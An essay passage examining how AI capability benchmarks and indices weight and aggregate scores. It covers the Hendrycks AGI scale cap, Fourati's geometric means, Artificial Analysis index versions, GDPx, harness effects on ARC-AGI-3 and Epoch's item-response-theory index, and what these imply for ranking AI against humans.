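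### A scale that stops at the human standard

By the same test, GPT-5 can't rank above the human standard under any weighting. It scores 100 in two rows and less in the other eight, so it can at most tie, and only if all the weight is on reading and writing and on mathematics.

But this follows from how the scale works. Each ability's score stops at 100, so an AI that does mathematics far better than a well-educated adult gets the same score as one that just matches the adult. No AI can score above the human standard in the table, even though, according to the paper, current AIs are far smarter than people at some specific tasks.

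Without the cap, someone would have to decide how much superhuman skill counts. If the other nine scores stayed the same, GPT-5 would need 530 in mathematics to reach an average of 100. Nobody has defined a score of 530, which could mean solving 5.3 times as many problems or solving the same problems in less than a fifth of the time. The two definitions would give different totals.

Because of the cap, an AI can reach a total of 100 only by meeting the standard in every row that has any weight. So as long as all ten weights are positive, their sizes don't affect whether a system counts as AGI, which makes this a definition based on dominance. The weights affect only scores below 100, which describe how far a system still has to go.

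Hendrycks and colleagues describe the standard of 100 as a highly proficient individual who has mastered all ten areas, not the average of a group of people. This is a higher standard than having a college degree. A typical graduate who had forgotten most of their calculus would score below 100 in mathematics. GPT-5 would score higher than this graduate in mathematics but lower in other areas, so which of them ranked higher overall would depend on the weights.

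### Other ways of averaging

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. He suggests rules that penalize uneven scores, such as the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root.

Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57. The geometric mean reduces it to 16, and the stricter harmonic mean reduces it to 0. He then averages over the range of rules from the plain mean to the harmonic mean, which gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

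GPT-5's 16 depends heavily on how zeros are handled. It scores 0 in long-term memory storage, and multiplying by 0 gives 0 however good the other nine scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Using one millionth of the human standard reproduces his 16, while one hundredth would give 39. An examiner can hardly measure the difference between these two levels of memory, but it more than doubles the total.

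Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 in memory storage and is otherwise the same. The plain average rises by 3 points, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to about 55. The geometric mean may be the right way to treat a real bottleneck, since a mind that can't store anything new is badly limited whatever else it can do. But it could also make a modest gain in one ability look like a large step towards AGI.

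Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results of 10 to 18 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. This is weak evidence, because a share of puzzles solved is a different quantity from a share of human ability, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched the 58 instead.

None of these rules can put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5. If GPT-4 doesn't beat GPT-5 in any row, GPT-5's total is at least as high under every rule where a higher score in a row never lowers the total. A model that leads in every row therefore can't be overtaken by changing the weights or by switching to another such rule.

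### When an index gets a new version

Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that combines several tests of AI models into one number. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 on 27 October. It gives knowledge work, coding, science and a general category a quarter of the weight each. Nine tests within these categories each get between 5 and 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* has since reported a new leader, Claude Fable 5.2, with 65.

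A small change in the weights can reverse a one-point lead. Suppose Opus 5.5 were 10 points ahead on one test and Astra 10 points ahead on another. Moving 5 per cent of the total weight from the first test to the second would produce a tie. Rounding also makes the lead uncertain, since scores reported as 58 and 57 could differ by anything from almost nothing to almost 2 points.

The tests also change often. Version 5 added two tests, upgraded three and dropped three. In September, Artificial Analysis had already removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models were scoring close to the maximum. It had also given more weight to tests with unpublished questions, which developers can't train on. The company's methodology page lists nine current tests and 14 retired ones.

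These are good reasons for change, but the changes make scores from different versions hard to compare. A model that scores 95 on an easy test with a tenth of the weight and averages 50 on the rest has a total of 54.5. If the examiner drops the easy test, the total falls to 50, although the model is the same. If the leading models all score about 95 on the easy test, they lose about the same amount and their order hardly changes.

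A new version can also change the gaps between models. With version 5, the best model's lead over the best "open weights" model, one that anyone can download and run, grew from 3 points to 12. Without results for the same models on both versions, nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the new tests and how much from newly released models.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI affects some fields much more than others. Their benchmark, GDPx, instead covers 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and trading. It gives government and real estate tasks a weight of zero, although a civil service choosing an AI might care most about the government tasks.

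GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx overall, but Kan and colleagues found it bad at software engineering, so a software company could reasonably rank another model above it. Similarly, the blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, considers GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but thinks it has become less useful in many ways, and still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5.

These results don't show whether any model ranks above or below people, because the Artificial Analysis index has no human score to compare with a model's 58 or 65.

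### One model, two interfaces

ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in the series that began with Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, compares AI systems with people. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) explains that the scoring compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people needed on their first attempt. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

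GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on this benchmark with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's report on its September 2026 tests. A harness is the software that passes each observation to the model and each action back to the game. The games and their weights were the same in both cases.

The two harnesses differ in what the model can keep from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that it can build on earlier work. The two headline figures come from different settings for how long the model reasons, so a fair comparison uses the same setting for both:

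| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the reasoning setting hardly matters. Without it, the same setting can change the score by 45 points.

This changes the agent being scored, which reweighting the games cannot do. A model that loses most of its earlier reasoning after each move behaves differently from one that keeps it, so in Legg and Hutter's terms the two scores belong to two agents built from the same model.

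OpenAI had been puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) traced them to the same two features, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, being off. With both on, Sol solved all six levels of one game, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They report a score of 99 per cent with models that ARC Prize had scored far lower. But ARC Prize hasn't verified this result, and the team used the public games, reran those with poor scores using a stronger model, and kept the better result.

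Comparisons are misleading when they mix harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely quoted comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both use that harness, Astra's lead falls from 92 points to 55.

Whether Astra ranks above or below the human baseline depends on the harness. With the Standard harness, it falls well short of the baseline. With the adapter, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. If we count only who used fewer actions on each level, each of the remaining 4 per cent of levels would need 24 times the weight of each other level to cancel Astra's lead.

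Which harness is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use the adapter. For a comparison with people, though, the adapter seems closer to the conditions the human players had, because they could remember their earlier moves, although they had no notepad and couldn't run code.

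The human side of the comparison also depends on choices about whom to count. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. This leaves out players who gave up, so the baseline is harder to beat than an ordinary person's record. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is about people as a group and doesn't mean that a typical person solved every game.

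Cost has no weight in the score. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a bonus for finishing, while Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 in total.

### Letting a statistical model set the weights

The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index for which nobody assigns weights by hand. It uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method gives every benchmark a difficulty and every AI model an ability, and assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the two along an S-shaped curve. In the simplest version,

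expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 per cent. With one more unit of ability it is expected to score 73 per cent, and with two more, 88 per cent. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. The models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, since a good result on a hard benchmark can be compared with a good result on an easy one. A fuller version also estimates how steeply the expected score on each benchmark rises with ability, because some benchmarks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

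This removes some arbitrary decisions, but the selection of benchmarks still matters. If four of the five benchmarks test coding, the estimated ability will mostly reflect coding ability. Benchmarks that nearly every model passes, or nearly every model fails, have little influence even if they test important skills.

The larger assumption is that one number per model is enough. On these curves, a model with more ability has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so the method treats any benchmark where that model scores lower as an error in the data. This is a reasonable simplification for models that differ mainly in overall strength, but it would be a poor one for the dolphin and the human, because the dolphin really is better in the pool.

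Epoch AI publishes an uncertainty range with each score, which helps readers avoid making too much of small differences. Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5 (range about 159 to 166) and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.7 (about 159 to 165), so it is unclear which is ahead. GPT-4, at 126 (about 121 to 130), is clearly behind both.

### Why varied tests give unstable rankings

A benchmark meant to measure general ability should include very different tasks, but systems are also most likely to rank differently on such tasks. If the systems rank in the same order on every task, most of the tasks add nothing to the ranking.

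Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt found this trade-off in existing benchmarks in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). Like Alexander, they treat a comparison as an election, with tasks as the voters and AI models as the candidates. They measured how much the order of the models varies from task to task within a benchmark, and how easily changes that should be irrelevant alter the overall ranking. Benchmarks with more variation between tasks were also more sensitive to these changes.

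Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of units, but it makes the order of two agents depend on which other agents are included. In the three-agent example without the dolphin, the human beats the coding program in the pool and in written puzzles but loses in code search, so the human's average rank is 1.33 and the program's is 1.67. If two more programs are added, each scoring 0.6 in code search and 0 in everything else, the human drops to fourth in code search and to an average rank of 2, while the first program's average stays at 1.67. That program now comes first, although neither its scores nor the human's have changed. A company could therefore improve its model's standing against people by entering more models.

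### Which comparisons with people hold up?

Comparisons of a single ability hold up best because they need no weights between abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a 0 for storing new long-term memories, which includes recalling a conversation from the day before. A well-educated adult is ahead of GPT-5 on this ability, whatever weight memory is given. Astra's efficiency in the ARC-AGI-3 games is a similar result in AI's favor, provided one specifies the harness and the human baseline.

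Such results don't give an overall ranking without weights. Suppose an AI scores 100 in unfamiliar games and 0 in long-term memory, while a person scores 90 and 80. The AI ranks first only if the games get more than about 89 per cent of the weight. If the AI's memory score rises to 60, that threshold falls to about 67 per cent. If it rises to 80, the AI ranks first whenever the games have any weight.
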